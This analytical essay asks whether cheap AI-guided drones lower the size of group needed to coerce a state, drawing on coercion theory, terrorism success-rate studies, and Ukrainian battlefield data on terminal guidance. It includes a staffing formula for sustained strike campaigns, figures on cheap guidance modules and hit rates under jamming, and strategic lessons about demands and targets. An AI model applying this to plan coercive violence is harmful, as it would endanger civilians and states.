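# Is AI shrinking the minimum scale needed to coerce a state?

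## What it means to coerce a state, and what "minimum scale" measures

Coercion, in international politics, is the use of threats or limited harm to change what a state chooses to do. It differs from conquest, in which an army takes what it wants, and from revenge, which may come with no demand. Most of the scholarship concerns states coercing other states with bombers, blockades and sanctions, but insurgents, gangs and hackers also coerce states. How small such a group can be is an open question again, because drones that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars now do work that once took artillery or aircraft, and artificial intelligence (AI) does some of the steering, aiming and hacking that once took trained people. If fifty people can now force a concession that used to take five thousand, governments face many more potential coercers than before. Whether so small a group can do this depends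 first on what coercion requires, and much of that has little to do with weapons.

### Coercion, compellence and deterrence

The modern vocabulary of coercion comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1966 book *Arms and Influence* treated violence as a kind of bargaining. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force overcomes an opponent's strength without needing his cooperation. The power to hurt exploits what he wants, so it succeeds only if he decides to give way, and it works best while the coercer is still holding back most of the harm it could inflict.

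Schelling observed in a later chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, that landlords seldom remove a tenant by brute force, such as carrying him into the street, which might start a fight. They turn off the water and electricity and wait for him to leave on his own. President Harry Truman used much the same method on an ally in June 1945. French troops under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Instead of trying to force them out, Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army withdrew because it depended entirely on those supplies.

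Both cases are compellence, Schelling's word for a threat that makes someone act or stop acting. Deterrence, the other branch of coercion, keeps someone from starting. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait, but a compeller usually has to act first, hurting the target until it complies, and must be able to sustain the campaign for that long. The compeller also has to set a deadline, because a target with unlimited time has no reason to act. For a small group, the difficult part is keeping up a rate of harm month after month while a state hunts for it.

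Compellence fails more often than it works, even for strong states. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) cites a review of five studies that put the success rate at about 35 percent. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) gives estimates of 18, 29 and 31 percent for threats by the United States, depending on how one counts. *Militarized Compellent Threats* (Sechser) collects several explanations for why compelling should be harder than deterring: the challenger has to make the first move, yielding once invites further demands, and a compellent threat is more likely to offend national honour. The statistical evidence for this difference is weaker. One study found that 24 percent of compellent threats succeeded, compared with 63 percent of deterrent ones, but the gap disappeared once the study accounted for the losses each side expected from a war. All these figures are for coercion by states, so they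 don't give a base rate for armed groups.

A coercer can win a concession by punishment, which makes resisting more painful, or by denial, which convinces the state that resisting cannot succeed. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, compared the two across thirty-three strategic air campaigns of the twentieth century. (Pape writes "coercion" for what Schelling called compellence.) With conventional weapons, punishment rarely worked, and when coercion did succeed, it was by denial. American bombing of North Vietnam failed from 1965 to 1968 but succeeded in 1972, when Hanoi was mounting a large conventional offensive that relied on supplies aircraft could destroy. Even then, North Vietnam conceded only what the bombing had denied it, accepting a ceasefire but keeping the territory it already held in the South.

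Bombers deliver far more explosive than small drones and still mostly failed to coerce states through punishment, which is a reason to doubt that small drones could. Schelling's examples suggest otherwise. The Jewish underground in Palestine could not expel the British in the late 1940s, but its terrorism caused enough pain and fear to eventually influence Britain's decision. The two views can be reconciled, because Pape allowed that punishment can work when the target's core values are not at stake, and Palestine was not the British homeland.

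### When a state gives in

Pape wrote the target's decision as a short equation:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value of resisting. B is what the state keeps if resistance succeeds, and p(B) is the probability that it succeeds. C is the harm the state may suffer by holding out, and p(C) is the probability of suffering it. The state concedes when R falls below zero. Punishment raises C, and denial lowers p(B). B changes little, because a coercer can seldom persuade a government that it does not want its own territory.

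Conceding can carry costs of its own. Biddle stresses humiliation, which compellence makes hard to hide because everyone can see the target comply. In *Goliath’s Curse*, the political scientist Todd Sechser argues that states resist much stronger challengers partly to protect their reputations, and that a challenger can offset this by asking for less or by paying something in return. Writing L for the cost of looking weak, the condition for conceding becomes:

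C × p(C) > B × p(B) + L

A state concedes when the expected harm from resisting exceeds the value of what is demanded, discounted by the chance of keeping it, plus the standing it would lose by giving in. Suppose a road is worth 100 to a government, which thinks it has an 80 percent chance of holding it and would lose 40 in standing by giving in. The government holds out until the expected harm exceeds 120. An attacker can do more damage, or it can lower that threshold to 60 by convincing the government that the chance of holding the road is really 20 percent.

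L is probably high when the coercer is small. A government that gives in to a great power can say it had no choice, but one that gives in to a few hundred gunmen shows other gangs how little force it takes to make it concede. This is a conjecture, since the work on reputation mostly concerns states. If it holds, small groups should do better with modest demands that a government can meet quietly.

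### Why harm is not enough

Destruction has long been cheap, but arsonists have generally not dictated policy to governments. Schelling's 1966 preface, reproduced in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), gives the example of a delinquent who, for the price of a box of matches, can burn down in an hour a house that took years of labour to build.

One reason is that harm to the population does not necessarily affect the people who decide. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 terrified Londoners, but Schelling pointed out that to Churchill and his government they were a cause of inefficiency that made people late for work. Harm can also make a target more determined to resist. *Coercion and Provocation* calls this effect provocation, traces it to reputation and honour, and uses survey experiments to test whether it is real or an artefact of how observers interpret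 a crisis. When provocation occurs, an attack raises both L and C, so the attacker may gain nothing.

The other reason is that threatened harm is only one of coercion's three parts. Pauly lists the others as a demand and an assurance, meaning a believable promise that the harm will stop, or never start, if the target complies. The target cannot comply without a demand, and it has no reason to comply without an assurance. During the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them. He had concluded that nothing he did would lift the sanctions, so he defied the inspectors. The condition above can account for this if we add to its right-hand side any harm the state expects to suffer even after conceding. If the government with the road expects to lose 50 to attacks whatever it does, expected harm has to pass 170 before it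 yields.

Strong coercers have trouble with assurance because the steps that make their threats believable make their promises of restraint less so. Small groups have a different problem. One reason Pauly gives for targets to doubt a promise is that other coercers have their own interests and their own means of punishing, and cheap weapons increase the number of such coercers. If one faction can buy attack drones, so can its rivals and its own dissidents, which makes its leader's promise that the attacks will end less credible. The number of people needed to hurt a state could well fall sharply while the number needed to coerce it barely changes.

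Drones may also make coercion harder. Grieco and Hutto (2026), in *Can Drones Coerce?*, studied American drone strikes on terrorist groups and concluded that armed drones are poor tools of coercion in counterterrorism. The strikes did heavy damage and wore organisations down, but they made it harder to send clear threats and credible promises of restraint. Because the study is about a state coercing groups, its finding does not transfer directly to groups that try to coerce a state, though they plausibly face the same trouble with signalling.

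### Threshold scale

Threshold scale is the size, in people, money and outside support, of the smallest organisation that can extract a given concession from a given state. It depends on both the concession and the state.

The size of the demand matters because larger demands meet more resistance. In the autumn of 1939, Stalin asked Finland for a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, anchorage in Finnish ports and a number of islands. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses the episode to show a trade-off every coercer faces, which is that asking for more raises the risk of refusal. Finland refused Stalin's terms, and he rejected its counteroffers. The Soviet Union then went to war for what it wanted and lost perhaps 127,000 lives. With the same army, Stalin might well have gained a few islands without fighting if he had asked for less.

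The threshold depends on the state because states have different vulnerabilities. Pape's list includes how urban a society is, whether its buildings are flammable, how easily an attacker can destroy its food supply, and whether its army relies on long supply lines. A country that gets its income from one pipeline has a lower threshold than a country with fifty. For some demands on some states, there may be no threshold. Pape found that states are especially unlikely to surrender homeland territory, and perhaps no number of small drones could force them to.

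Where some rate of successful strikes would be enough, a rough formula gives the people needed to keep it up:

**People needed = required hits per month ÷ (launches per operator per month × share that hit) + fixed organisation**

The fixed organisation is everyone the group needs for supply, intelligence, money, negotiation and holding ground, no matter how few people each strike takes. The number of required hits depends on what would make the state concede, so it rises with the size of the demand and with how much damage the state can absorb.

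In an invented example, a group needs 100 hits a month. Each operator launches 20 drones a month and 10 percent of them hit, so the group needs 50 operators. It also needs 200 other people, for a total of 250. If guidance software raises the hit rate to 40 percent, the number of operators needed falls by three quarters, from 50 to 12.5, but the whole group shrinks by only 15 percent, from 250 to 212.5. If the state then puts up nets and jammers that halve the hit rate to 20 percent, the group needs 25 operators and 225 people in total.

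Even if perfect guidance made every drone hit, the group would still need 205 people. Better guidance lowers the threshold only by reducing strike labour, which was a fifth of the organisation in this example. A group that needs 1,000 hits a month, with the same 200 people in support, would shrink more, from 700 people to 325 with the better guidance. Estimating the effect on a real group therefore requires knowing the ratio of people who launch and fly drones to people who do everything else.

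The formula is crude in at least two ways. First, it counts only people, but guidance also reduces the number of drones needed. At a 10 percent hit rate, 100 hits take 1,000 drones, and at 40 percent they take 250. A group short of money or parts may care more about saving drones than operators, and buying fewer drones may also let it cut supply staff. Second, the fixed organisation is fixed only in the sense that its size doesn't depend on the number of strikes. AI that sifted intelligence or handled extortion negotiations could shrink it directly, which terminal guidance cannot do.

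### The steps of autonomy

A drone's autonomy is how much of the mission its human operator hands over to it. Five levels of autonomy cover most of the drones that armies and armed groups use or are trying to build. Each level beyond remote control can raise the number of drones each operator can launch, the share that hit their targets, or both.

| Step | What the human does | What it can change |
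|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Flies the drone all the way to impact | The baseline: a pilot for each drone in the air, and a radio link to jam |
| Pre-set navigation | Enters a destination before launch | Launches per operator, against targets that stay put |
| Terminal guidance | Marks a target; software steers the last stretch | Share that hit |
| Machine choice of target | Sets an area and a type of target | Launches per operator, against moving targets and without a radio link |
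| Coordinated groups | Sets a goal for many drones, which divide the work | Launches per operator, and share that hit if they swamp the defences |

American policy draws its main line between the third step and the fourth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only what an operator has selected, while an autonomous one selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also places the boundary at the choice of target. Terminal guidance is therefore semi-autonomous, although press reports often describe it as a drone attacking by itself.

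Few drones have reached the upper steps of autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) likewise describes Russia moving incrementally toward machine decision-making. Terminal guidance is in use at the Ukrainian front, though it was rare at first. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine put on contract in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance.

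Automation also creates some work. Drones with machine-learning functions such as homing and target locking still need a person to identify the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), and they need people to modify and retrain the model when conditions change. A group that builds its own guidance software replaces pilots with engineers, who are harder to recruit. It can avoid this if it is able to buy the software ready-made. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms developing standalone software that fits many kinds of drone, so access to such products may matter more to a small group than the skill to make them.

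### "Cheap", "autonomous" and "AI"

Accounts of drone warfare tend to conflate "cheap", "autonomous" and "AI", and so use evidence about prices to support claims about AI. An FPV drone, a small drone that a pilot flies through its onboard camera into a target a few kilometres away, is cheap, but in its basic form it has almost no autonomy and no AI. The Israeli Harpy, a 1990s weapon that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, picks its own target without machine learning, and it was never cheap. Software that sorts hours of drone footage for an analyst is AI, but it doesn't steer a drone. A defence official quoted in the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) also distinguished autonomy from AI, saying that not all autonomous weapon systems will have AI in them.

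The Shahed, the Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, shows how easily a capability can be mislabelled as AI. Some newer Shahed-type drones can navigate without satellite signals. An analyst writing in Breaking Defense thought they probably do this by comparing camera images with a stored map of the terrain, a method that older guidance systems already used. The same computer probably also carries an AI model trained to recognise energy infrastructure, but the drone would still reach a power station's coordinates without it.

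"Cheap autonomy" can describe low-cost machines that carry out part of a mission without a human steering them, whether or not they use AI. Showing that AI itself lowered the threshold requires a narrower comparison, ideally between the same drone with and without the software, against the same defences. If a group coerced a state with hand-flown drones, the explanation is the price of the hardware, geography, or whoever supplied the parts.

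### The cost-exchange ratio

Price matters to the argument mostly through the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to make it. If a state fires a $1 million missile at a $20,000 drone (invented prices again), the ratio is 50. If it fires two missiles to be sure, the ratio is 100. If it switches to a $5,000 interceptor drone, the ratio drops to 0.25, and the attacker is spending more than the defender. The ratio can change that much within a single war as defenders find cheaper ways to stop attacks.

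A high ratio of the defender's costs to the attacker's can overstate coercive power, because it omits the value of what the defender's missiles protect and the size of the defender's budget. A $1 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $50 million refinery unit. At a ratio of 50, an attacker launching a hundred $20,000 drones a month spends $24 million a year, and the defender spends $1.2 billion. A state with a $50 billion defence budget can sustain that more or less indefinitely without conceding anything, while a state with a $2 billion budget has to start considering the attacker's demands.

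## How often small groups coerced states before cheap drones

Armed groups won concessions from governments long before cheap attack drones were available, so a concession to a group with drones does not by itself show that the minimum scale needed to coerce a state has fallen. Political scientists who tried to measure how often armed groups succeeded got answers ranging from 7 percent to more than half, mostly because they counted different things.

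### From 7 percent to 55 percent

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) compares the stated aims of the twenty-eight groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 with what they achieved. Using the whole list kept Abrahms from picking only the famous victories. The groups had forty-two aims in all, from driving peacekeepers out of Lebanon to founding a utopian society in Japan. He rated each outcome as total success, partial success, limited success or no success, and counted total and partial successes as wins.

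There were three successes, a rate of 7 percent. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, forced the peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army out in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, controlled the northern and eastern coasts of Sri Lanka from 1990. Economic sanctions, which few people consider a strong tool, succeeded 34 percent of the time, according to a leading study.

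Abrahms was generous to the groups in crediting terrorism with every win, even where a peace process might have helped. But his list of groups active after 2001 leaves out any that had already won and disbanded, such as the Jewish underground in Palestine. RAND, an American research organisation, avoided part of this problem in 2008 by studying 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006, including defunct ones. About one in ten of the groups that had ended did so because they had won, which suggests that the omission did not distort Abrahms's figure much.

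*The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Pape 2003) found a far higher success rate. Pape collected 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 and grouped nearly all of them into sixteen campaigns, eleven of which had finished. In six of those eleven (55 percent), the target government moved toward the attackers' goals. American and French forces left Lebanon. Israel withdrew from part of Lebanon, and later from parts of Gaza and the West Bank. Sri Lanka opened talks with the Tamil Tigers. Israel also released Ahmed Yassin, the spiritual leader of Hamas, though Pape acknowledged that the standard explanation was American and Jordanian pressure after Israeli agents bungled an assassination in Amman.

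In some of these cases, the government gave up little. Israel had already promised to leave Gaza under the Oslo Accords and was months behind schedule when Hamas killed fifteen people in two bombings in April 1994. Five days after the second bombing, which may well have sped up the withdrawal, the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw and accepted the Palestinian position on the size of their police force. Abrahms also objected that Pape counted the Gaza and West Bank withdrawals as two victories although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent over the same period.

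Much of the disagreement disappears when both sets of cases are sorted by what the attackers wanted and how much they got:

| | Pape: 11 suicide campaigns | Abrahms: all 42 aims | Abrahms: 8 territorial aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers got everything they demanded | 1 (9%) | 2 (5%) | 2 (25%) |
| Attackers got at least something | 6 (55%) | 7 (17%) | 4 (50%) |

Abrahms's 7 percent falls between the two rows because he counted the Tamil Tigers' partial success but left out four limited ones. Nearly all of Pape's campaigns were part of a fight to drive an army off land the attackers considered theirs, but only eight of Abrahms's forty-two aims were territorial. Most of the others were demands for a Marxist or Islamist state, or for Israel's destruction, and none of those succeeded even partially. If any gain counts as success, about half of the territorial demands in each study succeeded.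 However, the samples are tiny, and they aren't independent because Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers appear in both.

The choice of target also seems to matter. In Abrahms's table, groups that mostly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats achieved three of their fourteen aims, while groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their twenty-eight. He argues that governments infer a group's goals from the damage it does. If a group kills civilians, officials conclude that it wants to destroy their society and that no concession would satisfy it, whatever its leaders say.

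A simpler explanation is that a group able to fight an army is usually stronger than one that can only bomb buses. But if Abrahms is right, a weapon accurate enough to hit a radar or a fuel depot could help a small group partly by making it easier for the state to believe that the group's demands are limited.

Neither study compares terrorists with similar rebels who avoided terrorism. Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) makes that comparison for civil wars. She found that rebels who used terrorism rarely won outright and were less likely than other rebels to reach a negotiated settlement, although their wars lasted longer. Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) seems to conflict with this. Thomas found that in African civil wars, rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to get a place in negotiations and received more concessions.

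Both results can be true, because Thomas measured what rebels gained during the wars and Fortna measured how the wars ended. For example, Sri Lanka's government negotiated with the Tamil Tigers from November 1994 to April 1995, refused them independence, went back to war and destroyed them in 2009.

### Weak sides were already winning more often

Data on whole wars suggest that weaker sides began winning more often well before drones. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the material power of the other. He measured power by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's total to allow for its commitments elsewhere. According to his later book of the same title, the weaker side won 11.8 percent of these wars in 1800–49, 20.5 percent in 1850–99, 34.9 percent in 1900–49, and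 51.2 percent in 1950–99.

He attributes the results mainly to strategy. The stronger side won 76 percent of the time when both sides fought in the same way, for example army against army, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the time when their approaches differed, typically with a conventional army chasing guerrillas. Wars of the second kind lasted nearly five years on average, compared with less than three for the others, and a long war gives the stronger side's public and politicians time to lose patience.

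Strategy does not account for most of the trend, though. Wars in which the two sides used mismatched strategies rose from about 6 percent of the total to 22 percent. At Arreguín-Toft's own success rates, that should have raised the weaker side's share of victories from roughly 26 percent to 33 percent, much less than the rise he recorded. Nationalism and the spread of modern small arms, two of the rival explanations he considers, may account for some of the rest. He also scored stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, which inflates the weaker side's success rate. Whatever its causes, the trend began before cheap drones, so some of any improvement in weak groups' results after about 2015 might have happened without them.

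The weak sides in these wars were not necessarily small, though. The data covers only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, and the weak sides included large rebel movements, peoples resisting colonial conquest, and states such as North Vietnam. RAND compared outcomes by group size in its study of terrorist groups. Those with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. These rates show how much size helps, but not how small a successful group can be.

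Perhaps the smallest case of successful coercion is one that the political scientists Kydd and Walter mention, in which the Philippines recalled its troops from Iraq nearly a month early after insurgents kidnapped a Filipino truck driver. A handful of people can hold a hostage, but the kidnappers' gain was also small because the troops were already due to leave.

### Beirut, 1983

On 23 October 1983 a suicide bomber drove a truck into the building at Beirut airport where American marines were sleeping, killing 241 service members. Minutes later a second bomber killed 58 French paratroopers. Both contingents belonged to a multinational force that Western governments had sent to stabilize Lebanon during its civil war. President Ronald Reagan at first insisted that the marines would stay, but in February 1984 he ordered them onto ships offshore, and the French left by the end of March. Pape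 counts six suicide attacks in the campaign, with 384 dead, and quotes Reagan's explanation in his memoir that the United States could not stay and "run the risk of another suicide attack on the Marines".

Few attackers have got so much from so few attacks, but the circumstances favoured them. Lebanon was a minor interest for both governments, and they could comply just by bringing their troops home. The mission was also failing for other reasons. In early February militias took West Beirut from the Lebanese army, which the marines were there to support, so there was less reason to stay. The organisation behind the bombings was also larger than the group that drove the trucks, since Iran had sent Revolutionary Guards to Lebanon to train the militants who became Hezbollah.

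Hezbollah soon tried the same tactic against Israel, which had more at stake because it held a strip of southern Lebanon as a buffer for its own border. Between June 1985 and June 1986, Hezbollah carried out sixteen suicide attacks, killing 179 people, to try to force Israel out of the strip, but Israel kept it until 2000.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq

After the American invasion of 2003, Iraqi insurgents hid artillery shells and homemade explosives beside roads and set them off by wire, pressure plate or mobile phone. Many of these bombs cost no more than a few hundred dollars, and they killed more American troops in Iraq than any other weapon. The Pentagon responded with jammers, teams that cleared roads, and trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast. By 2011 Congress had given more than $18 billion to the office the Pentagon created to defeat the bombs. The new trucks for Iraq and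 Afghanistan cost more than $40 billion.

The United States spent far more on countering the bombs than the insurgents spent on making them, but for years this had little effect on policy. The war cost Washington over $100 billion a year at its height, so the government could absorb the price of the trucks, and in 2007 it sent about 30,000 more troops. American forces left at the end of 2011, as the two governments had agreed in 2008. The bombs probably contributed to the withdrawal, since casualties helped turn American voters against the war. But the Iraqi government that the insurgents were fighting stayed in power.

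Even with cheap bombs, the insurgency involved many thousands of fighters, and Iran supplied some Shia militias with armour-piercing charges. The bombs made it cheaper to kill a soldier, but the groups still needed people to watch the roads, hide the explosives, raise money and replace the members they lost.

### Islamic State drones at Mosul

The jihadist group Islamic State was the first non-state group to run a sustained campaign of armed drone attacks. The campaign was most intense during its defence of Mosul, a large Iraqi city it had seized in 2014. When Iraqi forces and an American-led coalition came to retake the city in October 2016, the group used small commercial drones, many of them Phantoms made by the Chinese company DJI, to drop grenade-sized munitions on troops and vehicles. General Raymond Thomas, then commander of American special operations forces, recalled that the Iraqi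 advance nearly stopped on a day when seventy drones were in the air, twelve of them directly overhead at one point. Coalition jets controlled the sky higher up, but the soldiers below had only small arms to fire at the drones.

*The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use* (Doctor and Walsh 2021) cites a count of 208 Islamic State drone attacks in Iraq and Syria in 2017. More than half took place in the major urban battles, and fewer than 5 percent were aimed at critical infrastructure such as communication towers. The drones substituted for the aircraft an ordinary army would use to support its troops.

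Doctor and Walsh judge the Islamic State's drones disruptive on the battlefield but of little use for coercion. The group was trying to hold Mosul, which it lost in July 2017. The researcher Håvard Haugstvedt, who counts armed drone attacks by non-state groups worldwide, recorded 252 in 2017 and 35 in 2018, after the Islamic State had lost most of its territory.

Losing the territory mattered because drones need somewhere to operate from. Doctor and Walsh argue that a campaign large enough to coerce a state would require space for the drones, repair shops, people to gather and analyse intelligence, and forces to protect all of it, which only an already strong group can provide. They expected this to hold even as drones improved. Much of this is the fixed organisation in the formula for people needed, and at Mosul it belonged to a group that governed a city and had thousands of fighters.

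Mosul is also an example of cheap hardware used with almost no AI. People flew the drones by hand, with the stabilisation and satellite positioning that were standard on hobby drones. The drones delayed an army for a day, but the Iraqi government conceded nothing.

### What one more success would prove

At Abrahms's rate of 7 percent, ten new campaigns would have about an even chance of producing at least one success without any change in technology. Three in eight territorial demands succeeded, and at that rate five new attempts would have about a nine in ten chance of producing at least one success. The samples are small and uneven, but these rates make a single victory by a group with drones weak evidence of change, especially if the group only gets foreign troops to leave a place their government cares little about. It would be much more surprising if a few hundred people without a sponsor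 made a government give up something it valued at home. Groups of that size rarely won in RAND's sample, and none of the campaigns described above achieved this.

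## What onboard AI adds to a cheap drone: the Ukrainian front

At Mosul, pilots flew every drone by hand, so the battle shows only what cheap hardware did. On the Ukrainian front, pilots fly similar drones with and without guidance software against the same jammers, which is close to the comparison needed to isolate the effect of AI. Ukraine and Russia are both states with large armies, so the war is not an example of a small group coercing a state. But it does give some idea of how much labour the software saves and how many people are still needed to support each pilot.

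### Why drones miss in the last few hundred metres

An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link to its pilot. The link needs a clear line of sight, according to TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, so hills and buildings can cut it. It often fails as the drone dives on its target, because the drone drops behind terrain and gets closer to the jammers protecting the target. Russian jamming increasingly breaks the link in the last seconds of flight, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026), so even a well-flown drone can miss.

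Breaking Defense lists pilot fatigue and poor training alongside jamming as reasons for misses. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, wrote that he ended his tour "a bit disillusioned" with drones that were so easy to jam. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) thinks Jajcay was right at the time, but that terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem.

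TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is a small onboard computer with machine-vision software. The pilot flies the drone to within a few hundred metres of a target, or up to a kilometre with a newer drone, and marks the target. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. While the link holds, the pilot can still move the aim point or correct the attack. A cruise mode also keeps the drone on course through a jammed area until the pilot regains control.

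The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) puts the cheapest version of the guidance at $150. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) put the price at about $70. A complete drone with TFL-1 was to sell for 18,500 hryvnias, or roughly $450, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). Any group that can buy the drones could also afford the guidance at these prices.

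### How much more often guided drones hit

The most widely quoted estimate comes from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It found that guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so hitting a target took one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Other reports give similar numbers. DroneXL cites preliminary data from one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent. A New York Times investigation, summarised by DroneXL (2026), reported that drones from a venture run by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, hit their targets more than 70 percent of the time.

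Many of these figures come from vendors. The Fourth Law says that TFL-1 makes missions two to four times as successful, but 24 Канал points out that this is a manufacturer's estimate with no published test method. A "hit" can also be loosely defined. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect guided drones to strike within a reasonable radius of the target, which may not be close enough to destroy an armoured vehicle.

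In trials of the TFL-1 module, all ten drones hit, but when Ukraine's Nemesis brigade used it in combat, only about half of the first twenty attacks succeeded, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Twenty attacks is a small sample, but it is enough to cast doubt on a true success rate as high as 80 percent or as low as 20 percent. At 80 percent, ten or fewer successes in twenty attacks would occur about once in 400 such samples, and ten or more would be just as rare at 20 percent.

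The brigade was new to the module and may have saved it for difficult targets, so its results could have improved later. The higher figures may also leave out drones lost on the way. For 80 percent of all launches to hit, at least 80 percent have to get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and TFL-1 does little to stop drones from crashing or being shot down before then. A two- to threefold gain in the hit rate seems a reasonable working estimate, and fivefold seems optimistic.

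Guidance also reduces the skill a pilot needs. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in thirty minutes to a day, whereas learning to fly manually takes many hours. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* reports that guidance can make even a novice four times as effective. This could matter more to a small group than the hit rate, because such a group has few skilled pilots and the enemy will try to kill them. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian forces hunting Ukrainian drone operators.

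### The cable that does the same job without AI

The main alternative to terminal guidance is a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russia was the first to use such drones at scale, according to The Strategist. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), a weaker source, estimates that 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones use cables. The spool adds cost and weight, and the cable's length limits the drone's range, usually to a few tens of kilometres. A person has to fly the drone all the way to impact, so a cable does not make up for a poor pilot.

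Fibre-optic drones make it harder to say how much AI has contributed. The hit rates above compare AI-guided drones with ordinary radio-controlled ones, so some of the gains attributed to AI could also have come from using a cable. A fairer test would compare AI-guided and fibre-optic drones against the same targets.

AI has a clearer advantage beyond the reach of a cable. Since late 2025, Ukraine has used large numbers of drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres to attack Russian supply trucks. They cost thousands of dollars each and home in on their targets semi-autonomously, according to RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026). Analysts counted 130 of these strikes on logistics vehicles in May 2026, when Russia had its first net loss of territory in Ukraine in years, though the timing does not prove that the drones caused the loss. Without semi-autonomous homing, hitting a moving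 truck 100 kilometres behind the front would take a long-distance data link or a much more expensive missile. Refineries don't move, so the long-range drones that Ukraine sends against Russian oil don't need this kind of guidance.

### How much autonomy armies were using by the end of 2026

Drones now carry out nearly all Ukrainian strikes. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that drones accounted for over 90 percent of hits and that drone units had struck more than 800,000 verified targets since January, according to Шподарева (2026) in *Дрони стали головною зброєю*. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported that by September Fedorov, no longer in office, put the share at over 95 percent. These percentages cover both hand-flown and AI-guided drones.

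The share with AI guidance is much less certain. About 0.5 percent of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had it, and an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense thought the military wanted at least half in 2025. DroneXL (2026) describes terminal guidance as standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, but a practice can be standard without most drones using it. In July 2026 the manufacturers Skyfall and Auterion began delivering 50,000 guided drones paid for by Germany, according to Janes (2026). That order equals about 1 percent of the 4.5 million FPV drones Ukraine built in 2025. These reports are consistent with AI guidance on anywhere from a tenth to a half of current drones.

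Letting a drone choose its own target is rarer, at least on the Ukrainian side. Defence ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The article also gives a drone engineer's account of one exception. About two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew toward Russian positions near Bakhmut with no video link and with software set to attack whatever they found. Drones sent afterwards to inspect the area showed that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

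Russia seems to have gone further. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, chose its own target when it killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Such cases are hard to verify because a drone that picked its own target looks much like one whose pilot marked the target before losing the link.

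Russia also has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, which makes jamming satellite signals less useful as a defence. On 2 December 2026 it struck Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. An analyst cited by Kryzhanivska counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against the city in daylight over 48 hours, and argued that Russia was using the raids to calibrate its optical guidance and checking the results in footage that residents posted. If so, even a state with its own drone industry needs many live attempts to calibrate its guidance software.

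Coordinating groups of drones remains the least developed step. CSIS found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine. The Fourth Law, a company that would benefit from excitement about swarms, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that people overuse the word "swarm", often for basic coordination, and that real swarms need communications that can survive jamming.

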